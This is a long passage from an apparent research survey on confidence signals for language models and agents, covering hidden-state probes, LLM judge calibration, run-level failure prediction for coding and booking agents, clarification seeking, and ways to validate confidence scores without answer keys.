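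A value can be readable from the hidden states and also influence what the model writes, but confidence in a verdict is a different quantity. The labels used by Yu and colleagues record which concern a text raises. The hostage case raises care for both the hostages and the man the model would have to kill, so a care detector could respond strongly whichever option the model chose. To serve as a confidence signal, a direction would have to reflect how well the considerations support one option over the other. Finding such a direction would require examples labelled for how good the verdict is.

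The interventions are also a reason to be cautious about high probabilities. Sauter and Schirmer averaged the differences between Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states on each original dilemma and on its altered version. By adding or subtracting this average, they could strengthen or cancel the model's response to family ties or suffering. The model's probability for a verdict then changed although nobody had given it a new reason. A developer could change the same probability through training, and a user who saw only the number could not tell.

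### Testing a probe for facts on contested claims

A simple experiment could test whether confidence signals transfer from recall to judgment. Researchers would fit a correctness probe on recalled facts, let the model give its own verdicts on contested questions, and see what the probe's score tracks. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

In the closest study, *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) fitted input-truth probes on uncontroversial facts and applied them to political claims. For each of 1,149 Wikipedia articles, a model wrote four true statements and a slightly altered false version of each, for example calling *2001: A Space Odyssey* a romantic comedy. They fitted an ordinary linear probe to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, along with two classifiers that used a few selected features or word vectors. All three classified 94% to 99% of new statements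 correctly.

The researchers then applied the classifiers, unchanged, to 360 statements on 12 disputed topics, such as election integrity and climate change. They paired each statement with an opposing one, so that liberals would be likely to endorse one and conservatives the other. They either left the system prompt empty or used it to tell the model to respond as an American liberal Democrat or conservative Republican.

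With an empty prompt, the linear probe gave the liberal-leaning claims a median probability of 86% of being true. The liberal persona raised this to 98%. Under the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50% for all three classifiers. Only the prompt changed between conditions, by one sentence.

A second set of probes, fitted on 8,000 uncontroversial descriptions of right and wrong actions, behaved the same way on 300 disputed actions involving topics such as abortion and gun ownership. The median probability they assigned to a conservative-leaning action being acceptable was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one.

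Accuracy on uncontroversial statements stayed high under both personas, except in one case, where a truth classifier's accuracy fell from 97% to 88%. A developer who checked the probe only on facts about films and cities would have wrongly concluded that it was robust to personas.

The probe may be correctly detecting what is true according to the point of view the prompt asks the model to adopt, and a relativist could accept this for the moral items. But many of the political claims are factual, so the score would still mislead someone who uses it to monitor truth. If a persona pushes the score for a well-supported claim about the climate below 50%, the score is wrong.

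The scores also followed the model's leanings. With an empty prompt, the model tended to endorse liberal positions, and the probes scored most of those positions as true or acceptable. This is consistent with the idea that the probes track what the model would say in its current role, which is closer to repeatability or training than to correctness. *Not One Belief* found a similar pattern for short factual answers. It fitted a probe after the model's first answer, then applied the same probe after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score moved with the answer the model kept.

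The political experiment doesn't answer the main question because the probes scored statements in the prompt rather than the model's own verdicts. GPT-5-mini also assigned each statement to the side that would endorse it, and the researchers treat those assignments as hypotheses. An experiment on the model's own verdicts could show whether a probe's score follows repeatability, agreement or the developer's policy, but not whether it follows moral correctness.

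### How confident is a model that judges other models?

Developers often use one model to judge which of two answers from other models is better. Some of these judgments concern mathematics or code and have an answer key. For others, such as judgments about essays or advice, the label is usually which answer a person preferred.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, fitted linear probes to predict whether such a judge's verdict was right. Their training data included about 10,000 pairs labelled by human preference and about 13,000 with a correct answer. They then tested the probes on new pairs from the same source and on two other benchmarks. JudgeBench pairs correct answers with incorrect ones, and RewardBench consists largely of chat and human preferences. The table gives the calibration error for three of the judges (lower is better).

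| Judge | Signal | Preference pairs | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Verbalized confidence | 0.166 | 0.188 | 0.038 |
| Llama 8B | Probe | 0.093 | 0.119 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | Verbalized confidence | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Llama 70B | Probe | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | Verbalized confidence | 0.194 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Qwen 32B | Probe | 0.077 | 0.059 | 0.106 |

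The probes were better calibrated on the preference pairs, so hidden states can provide reasonable probabilities for open-ended work when people have labelled similar work. On RewardBench, the probes were less well calibrated than the judge's stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probes' conservative estimates on an easy benchmark, where the judges' usual high confidence happens to match their high accuracy. They consider conservative estimates an advantage in areas such as medicine. Calibration still failed to transfer on the benchmark that relies most on preferences.

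Ranking was weak even where calibration was good. On JudgeBench, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges, and verbalized confidence did almost as well, at 0.47 to 0.69. The two signals are not independent, because each judge expressed its uncertainty in words before giving its verdict, and the probe could use that text.

On the preference pairs, the probe estimates the share of people who agree with a choice, because its labels record agreement. If 60% of people prefer the first of two essays, a perfectly calibrated score for choosing it is 0.6, even if the other 40% are better judges of essays. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work where nobody can supply the true verdicts.

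## Do the signals work for agents that act over many steps?

An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as editing a file or messaging a customer, and reads the result before choosing its next action. The work often ends in something a test can check, such as code that runs or a correct booking. This gives researchers correctness labels for the end result, which they don't have for moral verdicts. But they have to score a whole sequence of actions instead of one answer.

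### From an answer to a run

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books flights. It asks for the customer's ID, looks up the account, settles the details and makes the booking. The full record of actions and results is called a trajectory, or run. Trajectory-level confidence is the estimated chance that the whole run succeeds.

With entropy as the measure of uncertainty, U, the total for a run splits into a sum over its steps:

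U(run) = U(request) + Σ [U(actionᵢ | history) + U(resultᵢ | actionᵢ)]

Signals designed for single answers cover only the action terms, but uncertainty can also come from a vague request, the tools or the user. If a database is about to return an outdated price, the model's hidden state before the lookup can't reflect that error.

An agent can also reduce its uncertainty, for example by asking the customer whether they want a morning or an evening flight. A low confidence score early in a run may therefore come before a success, because it led the agent to ask. High entropy can also be harmless, as it can be with questions that have several valid answers. For example, the agent might do equally well by checking dates or budget first.

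An agent can also succeed partially, for example by booking the right flight with the wrong seat or fixing three of four failing tests. Most benchmarks record only pass or fail, so calibrating a signal on them counts a near miss as a complete failure.

Oh and colleagues tried three simple signals on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of businesses such as shops and phone companies. The signals were token probability, entropy and verbalized confidence, each averaged over a run of GPT-4.1 or Kimi-K2.5. AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69 across two kinds of business.

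### Why multiplying step scores misleads

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps and each has a 0.98 chance of being right. If the steps are independent and a single wrong step ruins the run, the chance of success is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45.

If errors are not independent, the share of runs that succeed can vary widely even when step accuracy stays at 0.98. If 2% of runs go wrong at every step and the rest never do, 98% of runs succeed. If each failing run has exactly one wrong step, 40 × 2% = 80% of runs fail and 20% succeed. A step confidence of 0.98 is perfectly calibrated in all of these cases, so we can infer very little from it about whether a run will succeed.

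Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, prove this in general and give the product that does work when no mistake can be repaired:

P(success) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

Here q_t is the chance that step t is right given that every earlier step was right. q_t differs from the step's overall accuracy because later steps build on earlier ones.

They measured the difference in ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores with a limit of 50 steps. The simulation includes an expert planner, so they could count a step as wrong if it moved the agent further from the goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the step accuracies gave a 0.49 chance of 20 steps without a mistake, while the measured rate was 0.62. At 50 steps, the figures were 0.14 and 0.27. The product was too low because mistakes clustered in the same runs.

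In about 60% of the runs with a wrong step, the agent later got as close to the goal again as it had been before the mistake. But only 10% of Qwen's runs with a wrong step succeeded, and 8% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the steps spent undoing mistakes. On average, the agents stated a confidence of about 0.85 in their first wrong action.

In practice, people multiply the confidence an agent reports at each step, which introduces a larger error. If the agent reports 0.98 per step and its true accuracy is 0.95, each report is off by only 0.03. After 40 independent steps, the product of the reports is 0.45, while the true chance that every step is correct is 0.13. Lin and colleagues found similar growth in chains of just four unrelated questions, where calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 per question became 0.36 to 0.53 for the chain. In the one condition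 with measurable dependence between the answers, compounded overconfidence contributed about 0.47 to the error and dependence only about 0.05.

### Does stated confidence beat counting steps?

Long runs tend to fail, so the number of steps taken so far is a crude predictor of failure. Lin and colleagues used it as a baseline in their experiments. At each step, the agent stated its confidence in the current action and estimated the chance that the whole run would succeed. The table shows how well each signal predicted the final outcome. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several articles, and the runs on them averaged about three steps.

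| Task and model | Stated chance of success (AUROC) | Product of step confidences (AUROC) | Step number alone (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

On the long ALFWorld runs, the number of steps predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence. Llama's stated confidence predicted success worse than chance. On HotpotQA, the differences were too uncertain to rank the signals. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence predicted success better than the step count on the same questions, but its calibration error was 0.248, twice that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-32B.

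Rescaling Llama's scores cut their calibration error from 0.650 to below 0.001, but their AUROC was 0.498, which is about chance. The rescaling had replaced nearly every score with the average success rate.

Pooling all the steps also hid a drift in calibration. Qwen3.5-9B's stated chance of success was on average 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. All four combinations of model and task became overconfident late in the run, which is when a warning matters most. Qwen's confidence in its individual actions was too low throughout, so we can't infer the calibration of one score from that of the other.

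### Adapting single-answer signals

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested a wider range of signals. Five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3, carried out 478 tasks from the tool-calling benchmark BFCL-v4 and three parts of τ²-bench. For signals based on agreement, the researchers ran each task three more times.

| Signal | Extra runs | Average AUROC of the best version |
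|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | 0 | 0.628 |
| The model's assessment of its own transcript | 0 | 0.691 |
| Agreement on the types of action taken | 3 | 0.705 |
| Agreement between final messages | 3 | 0.603 |
| Another model's judgment of whether runs reached the same outcome | 3 | 0.686 |

These averages overstate how well the signals would work in practice, because they use whichever version of each signal did best for each model and dataset. Nobody would know in advance which version to choose, and the results can differ widely. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging the action probabilities over the run gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first action gave 0.23. Of 240 combinations of token-probability score, model and dataset, 91 fell below 0.5. Some of these low scores are noise, since many of the datasets contained few successes or few failures.

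The model was asked whether it had succeeded at its run, and the probability it gave to "True" was used as a confidence signal. This signal was more dependable on BFCL-v4, where its AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.85, than on airline tasks, where it ranged from 0.23 to 0.66.

Agreement between runs, like agreement between single answers, is an unreliable signal when an agent fails consistently. GPT-4o-mini completed only 11% of telecom tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing one failed run with another, and AUROC fell to 0.34. Agreement is also awkward to use on live systems, because repeating a run repeats its actions, such as sending an email.

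Bouchard and Chauhan computed all of these scores after the run had ended, which is soon enough to flag a finished task for review but too late to stop an agent from deleting a file. When they repeated only GPT-4o-mini's next action on airline tasks, AUROC was at most 0.59.

### Transfer between agent tasks

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) combines many weak signals from the whole run. It turns the token probabilities into 48 features describing how confidence changes between steps, how much it fluctuates within a step, what the first and last steps look like, and how long the run is. A linear classifier then predicts success from these features. On the trivia benchmark SimpleQA, its AUROC was 0.752, compared with 0.699 for the token probabilities of the last step. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, its AUROC was 0.706, compared with 0.649 for the best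 of the simpler signals.

They then tested classifiers on benchmarks not used in training. The table gives results for the version that selects a subset of the features. Results from training on the target benchmark are in parentheses.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.732 (0.729) | 0.070 (0.082) |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.681 (0.665) | 0.064 (0.055) |
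| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.629 (0.706) | 0.304 (0.102) |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.792 (0.816) | 0.081 (0.048) |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.645 (0.644) | 0.504 (0.031) |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.689 (0.665) | 0.028 (0.055) |

The classifier trained on trivia transferred well to other general-knowledge questions but poorly to GPQA. On HLE, an exam of very difficult expert questions, the ranking transferred completely, but the probabilities were off by about 50 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the move from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. A much lower success rate on HLE would have the same effect.

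They also trained one classifier on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, which requires planning and tool use. It was better calibrated than a classifier trained on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142) but ranked runs less well (0.647 against 0.686), a respectable result for a task outside its training data. In all eight benchmarks, however, success is judged against a known solution, so the tests show that the classifier transfers between kinds of work but not that it transfers to work without an answer key.

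### Reading a coding agent's hidden states

None of these signals uses hidden states. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) fitted linear probes to the hidden states of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, as the models worked on 1,231 tasks from existing software projects. The tasks came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and each has tests that check the result. After every edit, the researchers saved the program and recorded whether it parsed, whether it passed all the required tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether the agent had broken a test that used to pass.

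At the best layer, the probes predicted whether the current program passed its tests, with an AUROC of up to 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna. They detected partial progress about as well. This gives a useful running estimate of partial success in addition to a forecast of the final result.

The probes also worked without retraining on the benchmark they had not seen, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.78 for full and partial correctness, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 on the original benchmark. This is much better than most of the transfer between trivia and mathematics described earlier. However, both benchmarks involve the same kind of work and the same kind of label, so the change is closer to moving between two trivia datasets. Transfer can still fail when the task stays the same. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) found in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*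 that probes trained under benign conditions did not consistently beat simple baselines when conditions changed.

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the state of the program several steps ahead. For Laguna, AUROC fell from 0.77 to about 0.55 at 25 steps ahead on Verified, and from 0.82 to about 0.65 on Pro. They interpret these results as evidence that the model represents edits it has not yet made. But the median run had only two edits in 52 steps, so the program may often be unchanged 25 steps later, which could explain part of the result. A probe that detects hard tasks can also predict failure any number of steps ahead.

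### Comparing runs of the same task

The effect of task difficulty is the subject of the most informative study of agents so far. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, asked how much prediction remains when the same model attempts the same task several times and only some attempts succeed. They used four collections of repeated runs:

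- about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama 3 models
- about 67,000 coding runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B
- about 6,800 runs by 17 models on tasks from ten domains
- 10,000 runs from Silva and colleagues' project, with ten attempts by each model at each of 500 tasks

As with pooled questions, an AUROC computed over all runs mixes two kinds of comparison:

AUROC(all runs) = w × AUROC(same task) + (1 − w) × AUROC(different tasks)

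Here w is the share of comparisons between a successful and a failed run of the same task by the same model. It was at most 0.00068 in these collections. If a monitor went from useless to perfect at telling successful runs from failed runs of the same task, and nothing else changed, the overall AUROC would rise by only about 0.0003.

The table shows how this affects a predictor based on the agent's visible behaviour in the Llama runs, such as message lengths, errors and repeated actions. The last row is a rule that gives every attempt the failure rate of its task, using nothing from the attempt itself.

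| What the predictor uses | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, same task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 steps | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 steps | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 steps | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 steps | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only the task's failure rate | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Researchers have reported AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94 for agent monitors. A rule that uses no information from the current run can match or beat that, so those figures don't show that a monitor can detect when a run is going wrong. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, the behavioural predictor's AUROC among runs of the same task stayed between 0.49 and 0.50, about chance, through the first 20 steps.

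Hidden states could contain information that behaviour does not show. To check, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues fed the recorded tokens from Silva and colleagues' runs back through the models. They fitted linear probes at four layers, after steps 1, 3, 5 and 10, to predict whether each run would eventually succeed. The probes' average AUROC for separating successful from failed runs of the same task was 0.509 for Qwen3.6 and 0.513 for Laguna. Only one setting differed significantly from chance, with an AUROC of 0.551.

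The probes could recover other information from the hidden states, including how long the run had been going and which software project the agent was working on, almost perfectly in the best cases. For Laguna, a baseline using three numbers that describe the run's length so far had an AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's across all runs, but like the probe, it was close to 0.50 within tasks. A control feature that contained the answer scored 1.00, so the fitting procedure worked. The Laguna sample was large enough to rule out a same-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weak signal of 0.53.

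This doesn't contradict Silva and colleagues' results. Their probes judged the current program at every stage of a run, while these probes predicted the final outcome within the first ten steps, often before the agent had made much progress. But Silva and colleagues pooled different tasks, so their 0.83 doesn't measure how well a probe would separate good attempts from bad ones at the same bug. The earlier results for single programs suggest that such a signal can exist once there is a program to judge.

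Failure becomes easier to predict later in a run. Among Llama runs that lasted at least ten steps, same-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one step to 0.60 after ten. It was also higher for weaker agents, at 0.83 for the weakest of the 17 models and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways, so capability may not be the cause. If it is, the leading agents of late 2026 will be harder to monitor than the ones in these experiments.

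How much this matters depends on how people use the score. Knowing a task's difficulty is enough to decide whether to attempt it. With a budget of 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn and 162 when the schedule favoured tasks that used few tokens and that Laguna had often solved. That schedule required each task's average token use, which a new user would not know.

Stopping a bad run early requires the same-task signal. A monitor that could stop Laguna's runs after five steps did not increase the number of tasks solved at any token budget. Simulated monitors began to help only when their same-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The real early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

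### What passing the tests leaves open

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. One run changes a single line, while another rewrites the whole module, renames several functions and leaves the user 600 lines to review. If both pass the test suite, they get the same label, so a perfect predictor of test results would give them the same score. Whether the rewrite was sensible depends on who maintains the code, what they plan to do with it and how much change they wanted.

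The final result also does not show whether an agent should have stopped to ask for clarification. An agent can correctly guess what a vague request means, or understand a clear request and fail for other reasons. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore gives each task in its clarification benchmarks two labels, one for whether the agent succeeded and one for whether the request left out necessary information. A probe trained only on the success label would conflate whether the agent will succeed with whether it needs more information.

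Instructions alone don't seem to teach models when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Their training method rewards a question according to how useful the user's reply is:

gain = log p(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log p(right answer | conversation without it)

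*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) has its agent ask a question only when doing so should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve the agent's later use of tools. One reward is based on information gain, calculated with probabilities from a separate, fixed model, and another depends on whether the request really was ambiguous. Both rewards need labels, and calculating the gain requires a known right answer. The tests use tasks with a complete goal that the agent can only partly see, but a person who wants "a cleaner codebase" may not have a complete goal for any question to uncover.

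An agent can estimate the risk of a mistake correctly and still not know whether to interrupt the user. Lin and colleagues define the value of an intervention as its expected benefit minus the expected benefit of continuing. Suppose two agents each have a 30% chance of being about to make a mistake, and asking the user would prevent it but cause 2 units of annoyance. The first might open the wrong file, which would do 1 unit of harm, so asking has a value of 0.3 × 1 − 2 = −1.7. The second might email a confidential document to the wrong person, which would do 100 units of harm, so asking has a value of 0.3 × 100 − 2 = 28. A confidence signal can supply the 0.3, but someone still has to decide how bad each mistake would be.

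## How could a signal be validated where there is no answer key?

To check an estimate such as a 30% chance of a mistake, somebody has to decide which actions were mistakes. Without an answer key, researchers can use another standard, such as later events or a panel's judgments, but a signal that passes is validated only for what that standard measures.

### Forecasts that later resolve

Forecasts can be checked against the outcome once the event has happened. Sarfati and colleagues used OpenForesight, a dataset of questions about news events, such as which court would hold a rapper's first hearing on a terrorism charge. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is usually given retrieved news articles, reasons about them, and gives an answer with a stated probability. They trained a probe on the model's hidden states to predict whether the answer would be correct, then tested the probe on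 3,020 forecasts.

The probe and the stated probability ranked the forecasts equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.76. The probe was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093. When the model stated a probability of about 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. On questions from two other news sources, the probe was still better calibrated than the stated probability, but its error rose to 0.064 on sports news and 0.140 on Al Jazeera. So calibration can worsen noticeably even when the task is still forecasting.

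A probe could score well on these questions just by detecting whether the articles in the prompt contained the answer, because the model was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the signal reflects how well the model weighed the evidence.

We can test the factual part of a recommendation by checking its forecasts. If a model argues against closing France's reactors because electricity prices would rise by 10% within two years, we could check that prediction only if France closed them. Even then, price statistics couldn't settle whether a lower risk of accidents is worth a 10% rise.

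### The distribution of answers from a human panel

Researchers can use a panel of people to test a score meant to predict agreement. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models predict how people had split on whether a post was hate speech, what emotion it expressed, and which chatbot reply was more helpful. They used five datasets and 60 combinations of model size, reasoning method and prompt.

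If a share *p* of people answer yes, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p), which is highest when they split evenly. Ni and colleagues measured two things:

- the correlation between the variance the model predicted and the actual variance, which shows whether it can pick out controversial items
- the average gap between the predicted and actual shares, |p̂ − p|, which shows whether it predicts the split itself

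A model needs to predict both the variance in people's judgments and the share who hold each view well. If 20% of people call a post hateful and the model predicts 80%, it gets the variance exactly right (0.16) but the share wrong by 60 percentage points.

The best prompted models reached a correlation of 0.46 on hate speech but only 0.23 on helpfulness. A much smaller model fine-tuned on human labels reached 0.55 on hate speech and 0.02 on helpfulness. A signal for disagreement therefore also needs testing on each kind of task.

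Ni and colleagues also compared asking a model for a percentage with sampling its answer ten times. Asking for a percentage gave a better correlation in 95% of 120 matched comparisons. The sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label, so the samples could agree even if the model predicted a divided panel. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement among a model's samples as an estimate of agreement among people.

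On the most divisive items, reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers beat conventionally trained models in only 18% of matched comparisons. In a small sample, their written reasoning was mostly based on the assumption that everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way. Training on tasks with an answer key may therefore make a model worse at detecting when people disagree, though Ni and colleagues did not isolate this cause.

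The panel also has to be large enough to estimate the distribution of answers. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people labelled 100 everyday dilemmas, and any two of them chose the same action only 65% to 69% of the time. Three people are too few, because if the population is evenly split between two actions, all three will agree a quarter of the time by chance. With 100 randomly chosen people, the standard error of the estimated share would be 5 percentage points.

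The same three people agreed almost perfectly on which action was best for the person described in the dilemma. Researchers may therefore be able to label part of a dilemma reliably even when they can't label the overall verdict.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) treats its majority label as a practical point of comparison, not as moral truth, because a majority can be wrong. It also records how often people chose each moral principle as a reason, since people can reach the same verdict for different reasons.

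### Stability when irrelevant details change

One could instead test whether a signal predicts which verdicts will stay the same after changes that should make no difference, as entropy partly did for the Reddit verdicts discussed earlier. However, it is hard to find changes that really are irrelevant.

For the experiments with irrelevant stories described earlier, Shaw and colleagues chose 30 short stories and 30 images, each set divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones according to people's ratings. They left out stories with a moral, and stories about events such as a death in the family, because grief might reasonably excuse someone from a duty. They put the word "Later" between each story and the moral scenario to separate them in time.

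On 500 questions about whether everyday actions were wrong, unpleasant stories raised Qwen3-4B's average probability of answering "It's wrong" by more than 20 percentage points compared with no story, and by more than 15 points compared with neutral stories. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the stories being unpleasant.

Shaw and colleagues did not test confidence signals, but others could use their data to do so by recording the signal on each original scenario, adding the stories, and computing the AUROC for separating verdicts that stayed the same from verdicts that changed. A high AUROC would show that the signal can identify fragile verdicts. It would not show whether the stable verdicts are right, because a model that answered "It's wrong" to everything would never change its verdict.

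### Reversal after expert review

Expert review is already practical on a large scale. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that warns of possible errors. Independent physicians rated the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

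Researchers could validate a confidence signal by scoring each recommendation, hiding the scores from reviewers, and checking whether reviewers overturn low-scoring recommendations more often. This test would fail if reviewers defer to the model.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found signs of such deference. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related questions that had reliable answers. Unaided groups of three were right on 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet got wrong. When Sonnet offered three candidate answers with short explanations, the figure fell to 20.6%. On the questions Sonnet got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points.

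The comparison was observational. Its raters were online workers, and experts may defer less. But any deference would distort the validation, because an error that reviewers accept counts as a good output. Researchers should therefore have reviewers write down their own recommendation before seeing the model's. Shi and colleagues suggest testing a similar change to how people receive AI advice.

An expert's authority also has limits. On the ventilator question, a physician can correct a wrong estimate of a patient's chance of survival, but medical training does not settle whether the younger patient should get priority because of age.

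### The results of acting on the advice

A tool that reviewers rate well may still not produce good results. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested AI Consult in a randomized trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. ReachMD, a medical education outlet, reports that 52 of the 103 participating clinicians had the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

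Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, reviewers who did not know which group a case came from judged the AI group's diagnoses more appropriate and its treatment plans sounder. A signal could therefore predict expert approval without predicting better short-term outcomes.

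The trial could have missed a modest benefit, because only about 200 patients (about 2%) had a treatment failure. It also evaluated the tool as a whole, not a score attached to each piece of advice. To validate a score, researchers could randomize whether clinicians see each recommendation and check whether seeing it helps more when the score is high. This would probably need a much larger trial, because it compares the effect of the advice between high and low scores.

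Results can also test advice only if people act on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. People rated the chatbot as more rational and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. By contrast, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships. Those findings are self-reported, whereas Maier and colleagues observed decisions with real money at stake.

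If researchers compare people who followed the advice with people who ignored it, they may measure how convincing the advice was or what sort of person follows advice. Randomizing who receives the advice avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose which results count. For example, whether a career change that raises income but leaves less time for family counts as a success depends on the measure chosen.

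### A test, step by step

Researchers should first define the construct by writing down what should be 80% likely when the score is 0.8. "The advice is good" is too vague because it could mean any of the things in this table.

| What the score should predict | How to label each output |
|---|---|
| A factual prediction in the advice will come true | Wait for the event |
| Members of a named group would agree | Survey enough of that group |
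| The verdict would survive irrelevant changes | Make the changes and ask again |
| A qualified reviewer would reach the same conclusion | Get an independent review |
| Giving people the advice leads to better results | Compare people randomly assigned to receive it or not |

None of these labels would show that a score is the probability that a verdict is morally correct. Researchers can still choose a standard to treat as evidence of moral correctness, but they need to justify that choice, and they should do so before they see which signal does best.

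The next step is to hold out whole types of task when fitting the signal. If researchers train on half of a set of medical dilemmas and test on the other half, they learn little about how the signal would do on career advice. Shi and colleagues kept two of their eight datasets entirely for testing, one on cultural knowledge and one on sabotage by agents. They used confidence scores to choose between the human answer and the model's answer. Choosing the right answer whenever either was right would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of dataset, signal and other settings, even the routing rule that did best on the test data averaged 0.3 percentage points below using only the human answers or only the model's, whichever was more accurate.

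Studies should also report results separately for each type of task. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) assigned every task its benchmark's average difficulty and got an AUROC of 0.806 for predicting which tasks models would solve, even though this method can't rank any two tasks from the same benchmark.

The signal should then have to beat both the surface baselines described earlier and verbalized confidence. Beating verbalized confidence can prove little if that baseline is weak. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that numerical confidence failed a validity check in every model tested, because the models gave the highest confidence rating on nearly every question. But in the forecasting experiment, the stated probability ranked answers as well as the probe did. A fair comparison needs a model and a prompt that give verbalized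 confidence a reasonable chance of being informative.

Ranking and calibration should be reported separately, because a signal can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), the answer probabilities of the model Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 but a calibration error of 0.331. Pooling datasets can also hide poor calibration. Shi and colleagues reduced the pooled calibration error by rescaling confidence, but the error within individual datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

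The last step is to compare attempts at the same item. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) closely reproduced a published result in which a probe appeared to predict success from the first four tokens of a mathematical solution. The AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, or chance, among solutions to the same problem. Bulut tested 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions, with 256 solutions to each, which was enough to rule out anything more than a slight average signal.

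Token probabilities show a similar but less extreme pattern. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four measures on five models using mathematics and science questions. Averaged across the benchmarks, every measure was better at identifying which questions a model tends to get right than which of its answers to a given question were right. The information about a particular answer was concentrated near the end of the response, so a signal read too early may miss it.

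*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports more encouraging results. With difficulty held constant, verbalized confidence had an average AUROC of 0.74 and the paper's own method reached 0.79. But the paper measured difficulty by how many of three other models had solved the question, which allows only four levels. Questions on the same level can still differ in difficulty for the model under test, so this method is a weaker check than comparing different answers to the same question.

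Researchers could have a model write several recommendations for each case and have reviewers judge them without seeing the signal's scores. They could then compute the AUROC within each case to test whether the signal can help someone choose between recommendations.

### What happens to a threshold carried over from trivia

Suppose software accepts an output whenever its confidence score exceeds a threshold that a developer chose on trivia. The share of accepted outputs that are good is

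share good = g × a / (g × a + (1 − g) × b)

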